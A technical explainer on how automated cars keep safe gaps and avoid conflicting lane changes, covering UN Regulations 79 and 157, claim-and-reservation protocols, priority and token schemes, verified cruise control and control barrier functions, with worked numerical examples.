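The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) sets the timing and the minimum rear gap for assisted lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator. The car may begin to move sideways one second later at the earliest, and it must reach the marking between three and five seconds after the driver's signal. At that moment the gap to a faster vehicle in the new lane must be at least

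S = (v_R − v) · t_B + (v_R − v)²/(2a) + v · t_G

with t_B = 0.4 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and t_G = 1 second. If the ego vehicle drives at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and the follower approaches at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the calculation runs as follows:

1. The follower continues at its speed for 0.4 seconds and gains 3.3 metres.
2. It brakes at 3 m/s² for 2.8 seconds, until the speeds are equal, and gains another 11.6 metres.
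3. It must then still be one second behind, which is 27.8 metres.

The critical distance is 42.7 metres. The formula treats any follower faster than 130 km/h as travelling at 130 km/h. Without this cap, the same calculation would give 80.7 metres for a follower at 160 km/h.

These constants come from the 2018 text. A supplement in force since January 2022 added a tolerance to the test, according to *UN R79* (2021), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The 42.7 metres does not include that tolerance. Germany had proposed a larger change, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would have let manufacturers use their own formulas if they followed the same safety principle. Germany argued that the existing formula ignores how vehicles adjust their speeds and so requires gaps that are rare in some traffic. Another document superseded the proposal.

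*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive the car themselves in a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h. Under the regulation, the car should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake at all. Where traffic makes braking unavoidable, the same limits of 3 m/s² and one second apply. The 0.4-second delay applies only if the car has detected the approaching vehicle's full width for at least a second while moving towards the lane marking. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds.

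If the sensors detect no other vehicle, the system must assume there is one at the limit of their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The regulation allows braking at 3.7 m/s² and, for a move towards a slower lane, a remaining gap of only half a second when the system is bringing the car to safety because the driver has not responded or something has failed.

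| Ego vehicle at 100 km/h under No. 157 | Rear gap |
|---|---|
| Follower at 130 km/h, seen for a second | 42.7 m |
| Follower at 130 km/h, not seen for a second | 51.0 m |
| Follower at 100 km/h | 27.8 m |
| Nobody detected, speed limit 130 km/h | sensor range of 80.7 m |
| Safety manoeuvre to a slower lane, follower at 130 km/h, no delay | 23.3 m |

A supplement adopted in 2025 limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025).

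These distances depend on the ego vehicle not braking hard just after it changes lanes. If both vehicles can brake at 8 m/s², and the response time and acceleration are the same as those used earlier, the worst-case safe distance for a follower at 130 km/h behind a car at 100 km/h is 56.2 metres. A follower that starts 42.7 metres behind and brakes as the regulation assumes is closer than the safe distance for about the first 2.3 seconds. After that, it has slowed enough for the remaining gap to be sufficient.

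When a slower vehicle cuts in front of an automated car and holds its speed, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds. The test applies when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a speed difference (v_rel) of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres, which is about a fifth of the gap the automated car must leave for others.

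The critical distance suits a planner better than the worst-case formula because, at ego speeds up to the follower's, the safe combinations of position and speed form a convex set. This is because the required gap curves upwards as a function of the ego vehicle's speed. Ahead of a follower at 130 km/h, for example, the ego vehicle needs 69.7 metres at 20 m/s and 38.7 metres at 30 m/s. Halfway between these states, at 25 m/s, it has 54.2 metres and needs only 50.0. The graph method can therefore use the critical-distance formula unchanged.

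### Swerving instead of braking

A car can also avoid a braking leader by moving into the next lane. Pek and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

t = √(2y/a_y) + δ

where y is the distance between the lane centres, a_y is the greatest sideways acceleration and δ is the delay before steering begins. The distance needed is whatever the ego vehicle gains on the leader in that time. With 3.5-metre lanes, a_y = 4 m/s² and δ = 0.3 seconds, the swerve takes 1.6 seconds. The table compares it with braking, for two cars that can brake at 8 m/s² and the same 0.3-second delay.

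| Ego vehicle | Leader | Braking needs | Swerving needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | brakes from 30 m/s | 9.0 m | 10.5 m |
| 30 m/s | brakes from 20 m/s | 40.3 m | 26.8 m |
| 30 m/s | stationary | 65.3 m | 48.7 m |
| 15 m/s | stationary | 18.6 m | 24.3 m |

Braking is better at low speeds and when the leader is travelling at the same speed. Swerving needs less distance when the ego vehicle is much faster than the leader, because braking distance grows with the square of its speed while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. For a stationary obstacle, swerving needs less distance above 21 m/s. If a wet road halves both the braking and the sideways acceleration, this threshold falls to 15 m/s. Braking and steering use the same tyre grip, so the ego vehicle can't do both at full strength at once.

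The 1.3-second estimate assumes full sideways acceleration all the way, so the car would still be moving sideways at 5.3 m/s when it reached the new lane's centre. Stopping that movement by the time it gets there takes 1.9 seconds of steering. The car still clears a 1.8-metre-wide leader in just under a second, so the estimate allows more than enough time to clear the leader but too little to settle in the new lane.

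The lane a vehicle swerves into must stay free throughout the manoeuvre, with enough room for the vehicle that will then be behind it. Pek and colleagues therefore prefer braking whenever another vehicle might occupy the space. They use the swerve mainly for a car that is about to overtake and already has a gap beside it. Such a car may close up on the vehicle in front before pulling out. In the table's second case, this shortens the distance it needs ahead by 13.5 metres. If a third vehicle takes the gap first, the car is too close to the vehicle in front to stop in time.

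Under the 2018 text of Regulation No. 79, an emergency steering system may not steer the car across a lane marking, although it may steer back into the original lane if the driver was changing lanes or drifting. Regulation No. 157, by contrast, allows an automated car to cross a lane marking in an emergency if its front, side and rear sensors can assess the risk.

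## How do vehicles avoid moving into the same space at the same time?

In the earlier three-lane example, car A in lane 1 and car B in lane 3 both plan to move into the empty lane 2. Taking turns to revise shared plans keeps them from moving into it at the same time. Cars that don't share plans must instead announce a lane change before starting it, and a rule must decide which of them yields.

### Claims and reservations

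*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) splits a lane change into a claim and a reservation. A claim, like a turn indicator, signals that a car intends to enter a stretch of a lane. A reservation is the right to occupy that stretch. Every car always has a reservation in its own lane, covering the car and the distance it needs to stop. A claim covers the matching stretch of a neighbouring lane.

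The car's controller has four states:

1. Driving: the car has reserved one lane. It may claim the lane to its left or right, if there is one.
2. Claiming: the car checks whether its claim overlaps any other car's claim or reservation. If it does, the car withdraws the claim and goes back to driving.
3. Ready: the claim is clear. The car may wait up to a set time before reserving the claimed stretch, but it must withdraw if an overlap appears in the meantime.
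4. Changing lanes: the car has reserved both lanes and moves across. When the time allowed for a lane change is up, it releases the old lane and goes back to driving.

Suppose car A claims lane 2 and car B claims it a moment later. The claims overlap, so at least one car has to withdraw. If A has already reserved the lane when B makes its claim, B has to withdraw.

The same check stops two cars that are side by side from swapping lanes, because each car's claim overlaps the other's reservation. It also stops a car from entering a lane that the car beside it is still leaving, because the departing car keeps both lanes reserved until it finishes changing lanes.

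This method uses a lot of road. With the earlier figures of 30 m/s, brakes of 8 m/s² and a half-second response time, a follower needs about 75 metres to stop. If its reservation covers that whole distance, it must stay 75 metres behind its leader. The safe-distance formula requires only 19 metres because it allows for the leader's own braking distance. During a lane change, the car must keep its reserved distance free in both lanes.

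### Why reserved stretches stay apart

Hilscher and colleagues wrote the checks in a notation they created for the purpose, multi-lane spatial logic. Its basic statements are that a stretch of one lane is free, that car c has reserved it, written re(c), or that car c has claimed it, written cl(c). Angle brackets mean "somewhere on the part of the road that the car can see", and "ego" is the car doing the checking. A conflict with another car c is then

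⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

or in words, some piece of road lies both in the ego vehicle's claim and in c's reservation or claim. The logic can also describe what lies behind or beside what, but these formulas contain no speeds or distances. Hilscher and colleagues originally included a way to measure length and were surprised to find that neither the controllers nor the proofs needed it.

The safety property is that no piece of road belongs to two cars' reservations. The proof assumes that this is true at the start and shows that no possible event can make it false:

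- Time passes, or a car accelerates or brakes. Every car is assumed to have a distance controller that keeps its reservation clear of the others. For example, a car may speed up only if there is room ahead for its longer stopping distance.
- A car makes or withdraws a claim. This changes no reservation.
- A car releases its old lane. Its reservation shrinks, so no new overlap can arise.
- A car reserves the stretch it has claimed. Its new reservation consists of the old one and the claim. The old reservation was clear of all others, and a car may reserve only while its claim is clear too.

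The property is therefore an invariant. The argument involves only two cars at a time, so it holds for any number of cars. Its last step relies on a lemma that a new reservation covers exactly the stretch the car had claimed. *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Linker and Hilscher, 2015) replaced the original informal proof of this lemma with a formal one.

The proof assumes that the distance controller handles ordinary following and that every car uses the lane-change controller. It does not cover human drivers who change lanes without signalling.

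It also treats each event as instantaneous and immediately visible to others. Suppose a radio message can take 0.1 seconds to arrive, and A and B claim lane 2 within 0.05 seconds of each other. If both check immediately, neither has received the other's claim, and both reserve the lane. The 2011 controller limits how long a car may wait before reserving, but it sets no minimum. Requiring each car to wait at least 0.1 seconds between claiming and checking would prevent the double reservation, because the car that claimed second would receive the first claim before checking.

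Losing a reservation message is more dangerous than losing a claim message. If car A misses car B's claim, B will still withdraw if it notices A's claim. But B stops checking for other claims once it has started to change lanes, so if A misses B's reservation, nothing protects the two cars.

### Asking the car behind

The basic controller assumes that a car can detect other cars' stopping distances. Sensors can measure another car's position and length, but not how well it brakes. Suppose car A is about to enter lane 2, and car H is 50 metres behind it in that lane. A's controller would classify the gap as free, but H needs 75 metres to stop.

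In the second version of the controller, A has data on its own stopping distance but only on the physical size of other cars. It can therefore check whether there is enough room ahead but needs help checking the room behind. After making its claim, A broadcasts a request. The car directly behind the claim in the target lane becomes A's helper if it is not changing lanes and the claim lies beyond its stopping distance. The helper accepts the request, stays in its lane and refuses requests from other cars that want to enter the gap. It stops helping when A reports that it has finished or when the time allowed for a lane change runs out.

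At 50 metres, H is too close to help and does not answer. A detects a car behind its claim but has not received that car's agreement, so it withdraws the claim when the waiting time ends. A also withdraws if the radio loses the request or the answer, so the lane change fails safely.

The danger is a car that A does not see. If the lane behind looks empty, A may reserve without a helper, even if H does not respond. Hilscher and colleagues therefore assume that each car can see at least as far as the longest stopping distance of any car on the road. A car travelling at 40 m/s that can brake at most at 4 m/s² needs 200 metres to stop, not counting response time.

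Cars with different knowledge can also disagree about whether a situation is safe. Linker checked the safety argument in *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL* using a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The original theorem still holds for cars that sense only physical size, but it no longer guarantees safety. Linker's proof files, *Theory Safety_Regular*, contain a counterexample with two cars in one lane. Car d is ahead of car c, and each is one unit long and needs two units to stop.

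| Point of view | Space of car c | Space of car d | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car d | 0 to 1 | 2 to 5 | none |
| Car c | 0 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |

Car d detects only c's body and classifies the situation as safe, but car c also has data on its own stopping distance and can detect that it is too close. Linker's corrected rules require the situation to be safe according to every car's information, so a car changing lanes has to account for the information the other cars have. How much the cars must communicate therefore depends on what their sensors can measure.

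*Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (Schwammberger, 2017) applies the same idea to intersections, where cars with limited knowledge of each other broadcast messages before turning.

A helper in the 2011 method only confirms and guards a gap that already exists. In Kim and Borrelli's *Facilitating Cooperative and Distributed Multi-Vehicle Lane Change Maneuvers* (2023), a car creates the gap. The first car of a small platoon moves into the target lane and slows down until there is room in front of it for the rest of the platoon. For a platoon of three with a chosen safe distance of 10 metres, it aims for a gap of 30 metres. If a lane change becomes infeasible partway through, the car returns to its old lane. However, the method relies on the platoon's cars sending one another exact forecasts of their motion, which is much more information than a yes or no.

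### Two cars that never get through

A car that never changes lanes satisfies the safety property. The 2011 proof does not cover liveness, the property that cars eventually get to change lanes.

Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, tested both properties with a model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a model. The search has to be limited to a small case. Linker and Hilscher had proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in an extended version of the logic, whether any traffic situation satisfies it. The controllers avoid this problem because they only need to compare the stretches of road that nearby cars have claimed or reserved.

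The model had three cars driving at the same constant speed on four lanes, numbered 0 to 3. Car A was in lane 2 and car B was in lane 0, partly level with each other, so they could not both be in lane 1. Car E was well ahead in lane 3, with nothing in its way. Every car could perceive the others' full reservations.

The model checker verified the safety property in under four seconds, showing that no sequence of events led to overlapping reservations. But it also found two livelocks, in which the cars keep acting without making progress.

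In the first, A and B claim and withdraw infinitely often without any time passing, so E never gets a turn. This could not happen on a road, where every action takes time. Schwammberger removed this case by making each car wait a fixed time between claiming and checking. The wait could also give slow radio messages time to arrive.

In the second livelock, which could happen on a road, cars A and B endlessly claim lane 1, notice the overlap and withdraw. Schwammberger added a state in which a car that has withdrawn must wait between one and four time units before claiming again. With this change, the model checker confirmed that both cars eventually change lanes.

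In the model, one car always acts before the other, even when both are due to act at the same time. If A withdraws first and has to wait, B can then find the lane free. Real cars might both withdraw at the same moment and wait equally long, so they would need to choose their waiting times at random. If each picked a whole number of seconds from one to four, they would clash again one time in four. Ten clashes in a row would happen about once in a million.

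Bounded waiting does not ensure fairness. Schwammberger notes that one car could win the lane arbitrarily more often than the other, and suggests that a car that has often gone first should yield. In the doctoral thesis *Distributed controllers for provably safe, live and fair autonomous car manoeuvres*, Schwammberger (2020) later developed controllers for intersections that address this problem. An overview by Schwammberger (2021) defines fairness as the absence of queue-jumping.

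The model checker needed up to 2.7 seconds to verify liveness for three cars and 1,025 seconds for four. With five cars it did not finish within a day. Extra lanes added only about 50 milliseconds each, and up to 16 caused no difficulty. The safety result is less important because the 2011 proof already covers any number of cars. The liveness result has no such general proof, so it is weak evidence about dense traffic. Because the cars travel at equal speeds, rear-end collisions are also impossible in the model, so it never tests the distance controller on which the safety proof depends.

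### Fixed priority

Cars don't need to wait and try again if a rule determines which one yields. Under Fabiani and Grammatico's 2018 rule, when two cars side by side signal towards each other, the car in the lower-numbered lane stays in its lane. Each car needs to know the other's lane, position and indicator, and both reach the same answer without negotiating. The rule was written for cars that share their plans, but a camera could in principle supply the same information.

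When two cars want to swap lanes, a missed signal is harmless if each car assumes that a neighbour will stay in its lane when no signal is detected. A car that misses its neighbour's indicator then treats the next lane as occupied, and the gap rule stops it from moving there.

The rule does not cover A and B, because their lanes are not adjacent. Designers could extend it so that the car from the lower lane also yields when both want the lane between them. It would then be dangerous for A to miss B's indicator, because the empty lane would look free to A, and B would rely on its priority and move as well. A would still yield if B missed A's indicator, so safety would depend on A receiving B's signal. With claims, either car can prevent the conflict by withdrawing.

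Fixed priority is also inherently unfair, because a car stuck behind a slow lorry in lane 1 would have to yield to every car moving across from lane 3, however long the first car had been waiting.

### Tokens for waiting

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) gives priority to the car that has been held up longest. Cars move on a grid in time steps. Within each step, cars ahead choose their actions before cars behind, so a follower already knows what its leader will do. Cars level with each other choose at the same time.

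Each car also carries a count of tokens. The count rises by one in every step in which the car can't make progress towards its destination, and it returns to zero when the car does. Suppose A wants to move from lane 1 to lane 2, and B is slightly behind it in lane 2. The conflict is then settled as follows:

1. A checks whether B could still stop safely if B braked as hard as possible while A moved over. If not, A may not change lanes.
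2. If B could, A sends B a conflict request.
3. The cars compare tokens, and the higher count wins. If the counts are equal, the cars' identity numbers decide.
4. If A wins, B has to brake and A moves over. If B wins, A stays in its lane.

A has four tokens and B has one, so A wins. If B had six, A would have to wait. B's count would return to zero as soon as B made progress, while A's would keep rising as long as A was held up. A car therefore cannot keep losing to the same car forever, which neither fixed priority nor bounded waiting guarantees.

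The method requires far more communication than the others. A car needs the position, speed, intended action and token count of every car near enough to matter. A camera can detect an indicator but not a token count, so the cars need radio. Cai and colleagues assume that no message is wrong or lost. If B did not receive A's request, it would not brake, and A could move into road that B still needed to stop. If the cars had different values for B's count, each could calculate that it had won. In the helper method, by contrast, a car that detects another behind its claim must receive a positive answer before it moves.

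Cai and colleagues prove that cars following the protocol never collide on roads with at most two lanes in each direction. The proof doesn't cover the opening example, because two cars can converge on a middle lane only if there are at least three lanes. They also prove that every car reaches its destination, but only when there are too few cars to fill the smallest loop of the road network. In 100 simulations on each of three maps, no cars collided or became permanently stuck, even with more cars than the second proof allows. By the end of each 250-step simulation, an average of 77 per cent of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, compared with 36 and 43 per cent on two grids of city blocks.

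## Can every vehicle on a busy road keep the rules at all times?

Suppose car M is driving in lane 1 when two cars from lane 2 start to merge, one into the space ahead of M and the other into the space behind it. A merging car gets more room if the car ahead of it speeds up and the car behind it slows down. M is behind one merging car and ahead of the other, so it receives requests to slow down and speed up at the same time, and it cannot do both.

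Loos and colleagues used the example of this squeezed car to show that lane changes that are safe for each small group of cars can be dangerous in combination. Rules for pairs of vehicles protect a whole road only if they never require contradictory actions from the same car. Even then, every car needs a legal next move at every moment, and a car that plans only a short way ahead can reach a position where it has none.

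### From two cars to a whole motorway

Loos and colleagues proved that cars under adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead, do not collide on a straight motorway with any number of cars and lanes. The proof has four stages, each built on the one before:

1. Two cars in one lane. The leader may do anything its engine and brakes allow. The follower may always brake, and may stand still once it has stopped. It may choose any other acceleration only while its gap exceeds the safe distance.
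2. Any number of cars in one lane. Each car applies the same rule to the car directly ahead. A stationary car marks the end of the lane.
3. One lane with entries and exits. Cars may appear between two others or disappear.
4. Any number of lanes. A lane change is an appearance in the new lane, a period in both lanes and a disappearance from the old one.

All four stages use the invariant already described for two cars: if the follower braked now at b and the leader at B, the follower would stop behind the leader. To see why this protects a whole line of cars, take car F behind car L, which is behind car K. Their positions are x_F, x_L and x_K, and their speeds are v, u and w. Then

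x_F + v²/(2b) < x_L + u²/(2B) ≤ x_L + u²/(2b) < x_K + w²/(2B)

The outer inequalities are the invariant for each pair, and the middle one holds because b is no larger than B. F is therefore safely behind K, so L can leave the lane without endangering F. Reaction delays do not add up along the line, because F's gap already allows for L braking as hard as possible at any moment, however many cars ahead of L braked first.

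A car may enter a lane only if the invariant holds between it and both its new leader and its new follower. This resolves the case of the squeezed car, M, because no car has to make room. M only has to keep its distance from the car ahead, which it can always do by braking. The car that enters behind M is responsible for keeping its own distance from M. If several cars enter at the same instant, the model adds them one at a time and checks each against the cars already there.

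The condition requires a long gap between cars. With the earlier figures of 30 m/s, a guaranteed 4 m/s² for the follower and up to 8 m/s² for the leader, the invariant requires 56.25 metres on each side of the entering car. The gap must therefore be more than 112.5 metres long, even ignoring the length of the cars. Cars that follow one another at the safe distance of 79.1 metres don't leave enough room. The proof rules out collisions but, like the safety proof for claims and reservations, it does not rule out a car waiting forever.

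In the model, the new follower also reacts to the entering car without delay. All the controllers run again at the moment of entry, so a follower that is too close to hold its speed brakes immediately. A real follower with a half-second response time needs the full 79.1 metres when the car enters.

The proof also assumes that every car uses the verified controller, receives accurate data on the car ahead within a fixed time, and changes its acceleration instantly. Loos and colleagues leave inaccurate sensors, curved lanes, and sensors that update at different times to future work. Only the two-car stage of the proof depends on the equations of motion, so improving the model of motion would not require repeating the rest. A manufacturer could also substitute its own cruise control after proving it safe for two cars. This could give a smoother ride than the demonstration program that Loos and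 colleagues published, whose abrupt changes of acceleration they describe as terrible for passenger comfort.

### Letting a program derive the distances

In the 2011 proof, people supplied the distance condition and a theorem prover helped to check it. In *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata*, Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn (2025) left the distances as unknowns and used a program to derive the conditions that make them safe. They modelled each of an arbitrary number of cars as a hybrid automaton, which switches between modes, each with its own law of continuous motion.

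Each car has a mode for closing up, used when the distance to the car ahead is at least d_appr, and a mode for falling back, used when that distance is at most d_rec. The distance must never drop below d_safe. For motion within a lane, the program found that d_appr must be at least d_safe and, unless those two are equal, d_rec must be at least d_appr. Suppose a designer sets d_safe to 20 metres, d_appr to 40 and d_rec to 30. Neither mode then governs a car that is 35 metres behind its leader, and nothing in the model keeps the distance from dropping below 20 metres.

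In the second example, a car may change lanes if the car ahead in the other lane is more than d_change away. The program took about an eighth of a second to derive that d_change must be at least d_safe. A person could have derived this by hand, but the method also works when each car has its own threshold.

The lane-change example is deliberately simple and checks only the car ahead in the new lane, so it would let a car cut in directly in front of another, which the entry condition of Loos and colleagues forbids. The model limits the cars' speeds but not their braking, so the designer must calculate d_safe separately. Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn also report that the program cannot yet derive conditions for the moments when cars update which neighbour is closest. An older program can verify those updates if someone supplies the conditions.

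### A legal plan with no legal continuation

A car following the rules in the 2011 proof always has a legal next move, because braking is always allowed. The gap rule with a fixed minimum separation does not guarantee a legal next move.

Suppose a follower is exactly at the minimum separation and closing at 10 m/s on a leader that holds its speed. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 1.25 seconds to match the leader's speed. In that time the gap shrinks by 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres, so the follower must break the gap rule unless it can change lanes. If the follower starts at 30 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s, and both brake at 8 m/s² until they stop, the gap shrinks by 31.25 metres.

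A planner with a short horizon can drive into this position while obeying the rule at every step it plans. In the table, the follower starts with 9 metres of free space (separation beyond the minimum). It plans three 0.3-second steps ahead, avoids braking when possible, and plans again after the first step.

| Time | First plan: hold speed | Second plan: brake at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9 m | |
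| 0.3 s | 6 m | 6 m |
| 0.6 s | 3 m | 3 m |
| 0.9 s | 0 m | 0.7 m |
| 1.2 s | | −0.8 m |

The follower's first plan is legal throughout. By the time the follower replans, it will break the rule even if it brakes fully. If it had braked from the start, it would have matched the leader's speed with 1.2 metres to spare.

The nine-second horizon of Käfer and colleagues is long enough to avoid this problem, since the planner would detect the conflict in time to brake. But the vehicles also need a joint plan that obeys both rules before they can start taking turns. An obvious way to get one is to take the previous joint plan, drop the step already driven and add a new step at the end. If two cars finish the old plan at the minimum separation and are still approaching each other, they can't add a step that obeys both rules. The vehicles then need a different joint plan, which may not exist.

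### Controlling how a plan ends

A terminal condition is an extra constraint on the last moment of the plan. A simple one requires every car to end the plan at least the minimum separation behind its leader and moving no faster than its leader. All the cars can then hold their lanes and speeds indefinitely without breaking either rule, so the plan can always be extended by another legal step. If the first joint plan is feasible, a feasible plan will therefore exist every time the cars replan. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

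This condition would suit the graph method. When the ego vehicle replans, the final speeds of its neighbours are already fixed, so the condition only adds an upper and a lower limit on its own final speed. However, it rules out some useful plans. If the leader in a lane finishes at 20 m/s and the follower at 25 m/s, the ego vehicle cannot finish between them, because its final speed would have to be at most 20 m/s and at least 25 m/s. The condition also fails where a lane ends, since the cars there cannot hold their speeds forever.

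The guarantee depends on the other cars carrying out their plans. Where they may not, the car can keep a fallback manoeuvre ready. Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek, in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, describe a controller that works in short cycles:

1. The ordinary planner makes a plan for several seconds, and the controller considers only its first part.
2. The controller attaches a braking manoeuvre to the end of that part. The manoeuvre must lead to a state in which the car can remain indefinitely without causing a collision.
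3. It checks that the car would avoid a crash over the whole sequence if the vehicle ahead braked fully.
4. If the check succeeds in time, the car drives the first part of the plan and stores the braking manoeuvre. If not, it starts the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle and keeps looking for a new plan that passes.

The safety proof is by induction. The driver can switch the system on only after one sequence has passed the check, and from then on the car always has a verified manoeuvre available. The proof therefore still holds if the planner fails, runs out of time or produces a dangerous plan. The planner could even be a neural network, and engineers could replace it without recertifying the whole system.

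In mixed traffic, a car must account for vehicles beyond the one directly ahead. The chain of inequalities for F, L and K holds only if L keeps a safe distance from K, and a human driver may not. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 79.1 metres behind a 4.5-metre leader. The leader swerves around a stopped car when it is 20 metres away from it. The ego vehicle then has 103.6 metres in which to stop, but with a guaranteed deceleration of 4 m/s² it may need 135.4 metres. The controller of Althoff and colleagues avoids this by calculating a safe acceleration for each relevant vehicle ahead and applying the lowest. It can ignore a vehicle if another one between it and the ego vehicle is travelling at the same speed or slower, on the assumption that they can all brake equally hard.

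No stored manoeuvre can prevent another driver from cutting in too closely. When a driver does this, Althoff and colleagues require the car to restore a safe distance within a set time, provided that the other driver brakes no harder than an assumed limit. If a collision is unavoidable, the car brakes fully to reduce the impact.

### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function offers protection without a long plan. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, start from a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. In its simplest form, their condition is

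rate of change of h ≥ −k · h

where k is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. A car that starts with a positive margin and always meets the condition never makes it negative. Fabiani and Grammatico's free-space agreement is a version of this for time steps, since it lets a follower use up at most half of the free space in each step.

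For car following, Xu, Xiao and Cassandras (2022), in *Feasibility Guaranteed Traffic Merging Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, use a minimum separation that grows with speed. Let d be the separation, v the follower's speed, u the leader's speed, a the follower's acceleration, T a time gap and d_0 a fixed distance that covers the cars' lengths. The barrier condition follows in three steps:

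1. The margin is h = d − T · v − d_0.
2. The separation changes at the rate u − v, and the follower's speed changes at the rate a. The margin therefore changes at the rate u − v − T · a.
3. The condition is u − v − T · a ≥ −k · h, which rearranges to a ≤ (u − v + k · h)/T.

The result is an upper limit on the follower's acceleration. It is linear in a, so a solver can apply it many times a second while keeping the acceleration as close as possible to the planner's target. The limits below are for T = 1.8 seconds, k = 0.5 per second and a closing speed of 5 m/s.

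| Margin | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m/s² |
| 5 m | −1.4 m/s² |
| 0 m | −2.8 m/s² |

### Weak brakes and conflicting limits

The last row requires the follower to brake at 2.8 m/s² or harder. Xu and colleagues limited braking to 2 m/s² in their simulations of two roads merging into one. Under that limit, the follower cannot brake hard enough to meet the barrier condition. One simulated car reached such a state behind another on the same road and broke the gap rule despite braking as hard as it could. A second car faced a potential crash while merging with one from the other road.

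At zero margin, the condition requires braking of at least (v − u)/T. Brakes limited to b are therefore sufficient only if the closing speed is at most T · b, which is 3.6 m/s here. Xu and colleagues make this limit a second barrier, with the condition

a ≤ a_L + k · (T · b − (v − u))

where a_L is the leader's acceleration. As the closing speed approaches 3.6 m/s, the follower must brake at least as hard as its leader. In repeat simulations with the extra conditions, both cars braked earlier and kept their distance.

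The proof requires all the cars to have the same braking limit, since otherwise a follower could not always match its leader. Xu and colleagues suggest that the cars agree on a common limit by radio. Their formula sets it to the hardest braking that any car can achieve, which the other cars could not match. The limit has to be the hardest braking that the car with the weakest brakes can achieve, and no car may exceed it. The guarantee therefore does not cover a leader that brakes harder than this limit in an emergency, whereas the worst-case safe distance does.

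Ames and colleagues still allow faster approaches but require a larger gap for them. The gap must be large enough to preserve the 1.8-second spacing throughout, even if the leader brakes fully while the follower brakes at its own limit. In their simulation, the follower starts at 18 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s. At those speeds, the 1.8-second rule alone requires 32.4 metres. The larger gap is 49.6 metres if both cars can brake at a quarter of gravity (2.45 m/s²) and the follower reacts immediately.

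Several barrier conditions are easy to combine when they all set upper limits on acceleration, as those of Xu and colleagues do. The car's hardest braking then satisfies all of them, if any achievable acceleration does. Conditions can conflict when one sets an upper limit and another sets a lower one. The gap rule can impose both kinds of limit because it makes a planner responsible for the distance behind the car as well as the distance ahead.

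Suppose the minimum separation is 20 metres and the time step is one second. Car M is 22 metres behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s and 21 metres ahead of a follower travelling at 25 m/s. If both neighbours keep to these speeds, M must drive at no more than 22 m/s to protect the distance ahead and at least 24 m/s to protect the distance behind. No speed satisfies both limits, so M cannot keep the minimum separation on both sides. If only the follower were responsible for the rear distance, M could drive at 22 m/s and the follower would have to slow to 23 m/s.

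Researchers have recently looked for conditions that rule out such conflicts. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that several barrier conditions can always be satisfied together if, roughly, the controls can influence each constrained quantity independently. The proof assumes there is no limit on how strong the controls can be. A car staying in its lane meets neither requirement, because its brakes are limited and it must control two gaps with a single acceleration.

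*SC3BF* (2026) includes limits on the controls and proves that, for a vehicle avoiding a moving obstacle with a known top speed, a designer can always choose the barrier's parameters so that every safe state has a permitted control. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) addresses recursive feasibility for several connected vehicles that learn to drive.

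### What a relaxed rule still guarantees

If no plan satisfies the gap rule, a designer can soften it, as Hasanzadeh and colleagues do with preferred gaps, by requiring only d + ε ≥ d^s and penalizing the violation ε. A large enough ε satisfies this constraint at any separation, so the gap rule can no longer prevent the solver from finding a plan.

However, the solver's plan may include a crash. If the minimum separation is 20 metres, a follower closing at 10 m/s from exactly that distance comes within 13.75 metres, which leaves 9.25 metres between the bumpers of two 4.5-metre cars. If the minimum is 10 metres, the separation falls to 3.75 metres, which is less than a car length, so the cars collide. The solver accepts both plans. A relaxed gap rule therefore also needs a hard lower limit, and that limit can again leave the planner with no feasible plan.

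If the rule is relaxed, vehicles that take turns revising their plans also can no longer stop at any time with a joint plan that obeys the rules. They are guaranteed only that the total cost will fall, and only if both cars in a pair receive the same penalty for a violation and the total counts it once. If their penalties differ, one car's revision can raise its neighbour's penalty by more than it lowers its own cost.

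Instead of relaxing the distance, designers can let the car miss its desired speed and keep the barrier condition hard, as Ames and colleagues do. If another driver cuts in and makes the margin h negative, −k · h becomes positive, so the condition requires the margin to grow. With the earlier values of T and k and two cars at equal speeds, a shortfall of 10 metres requires the follower to brake at 2.8 m/s² or harder. As long as the follower meets the condition, the shortfall shrinks by at least 39 per cent every second.

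*A verification framework for behavioral safety of self-driving cars* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) allows a car to breach the strict safe distance temporarily if it keeps to a smaller minimum and is acting to restore the gap. During the breach, the car can be sure of avoiding a collision only if its leader brakes more gently than the strict distance allows for. In the 30 m/s example, if the gap drops from the safe 79.1 metres to 60, the follower can still stop in time if the leader brakes at just under 6 m/s², but not if it brakes harder.

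## What justifies the rules and the numbers in them?

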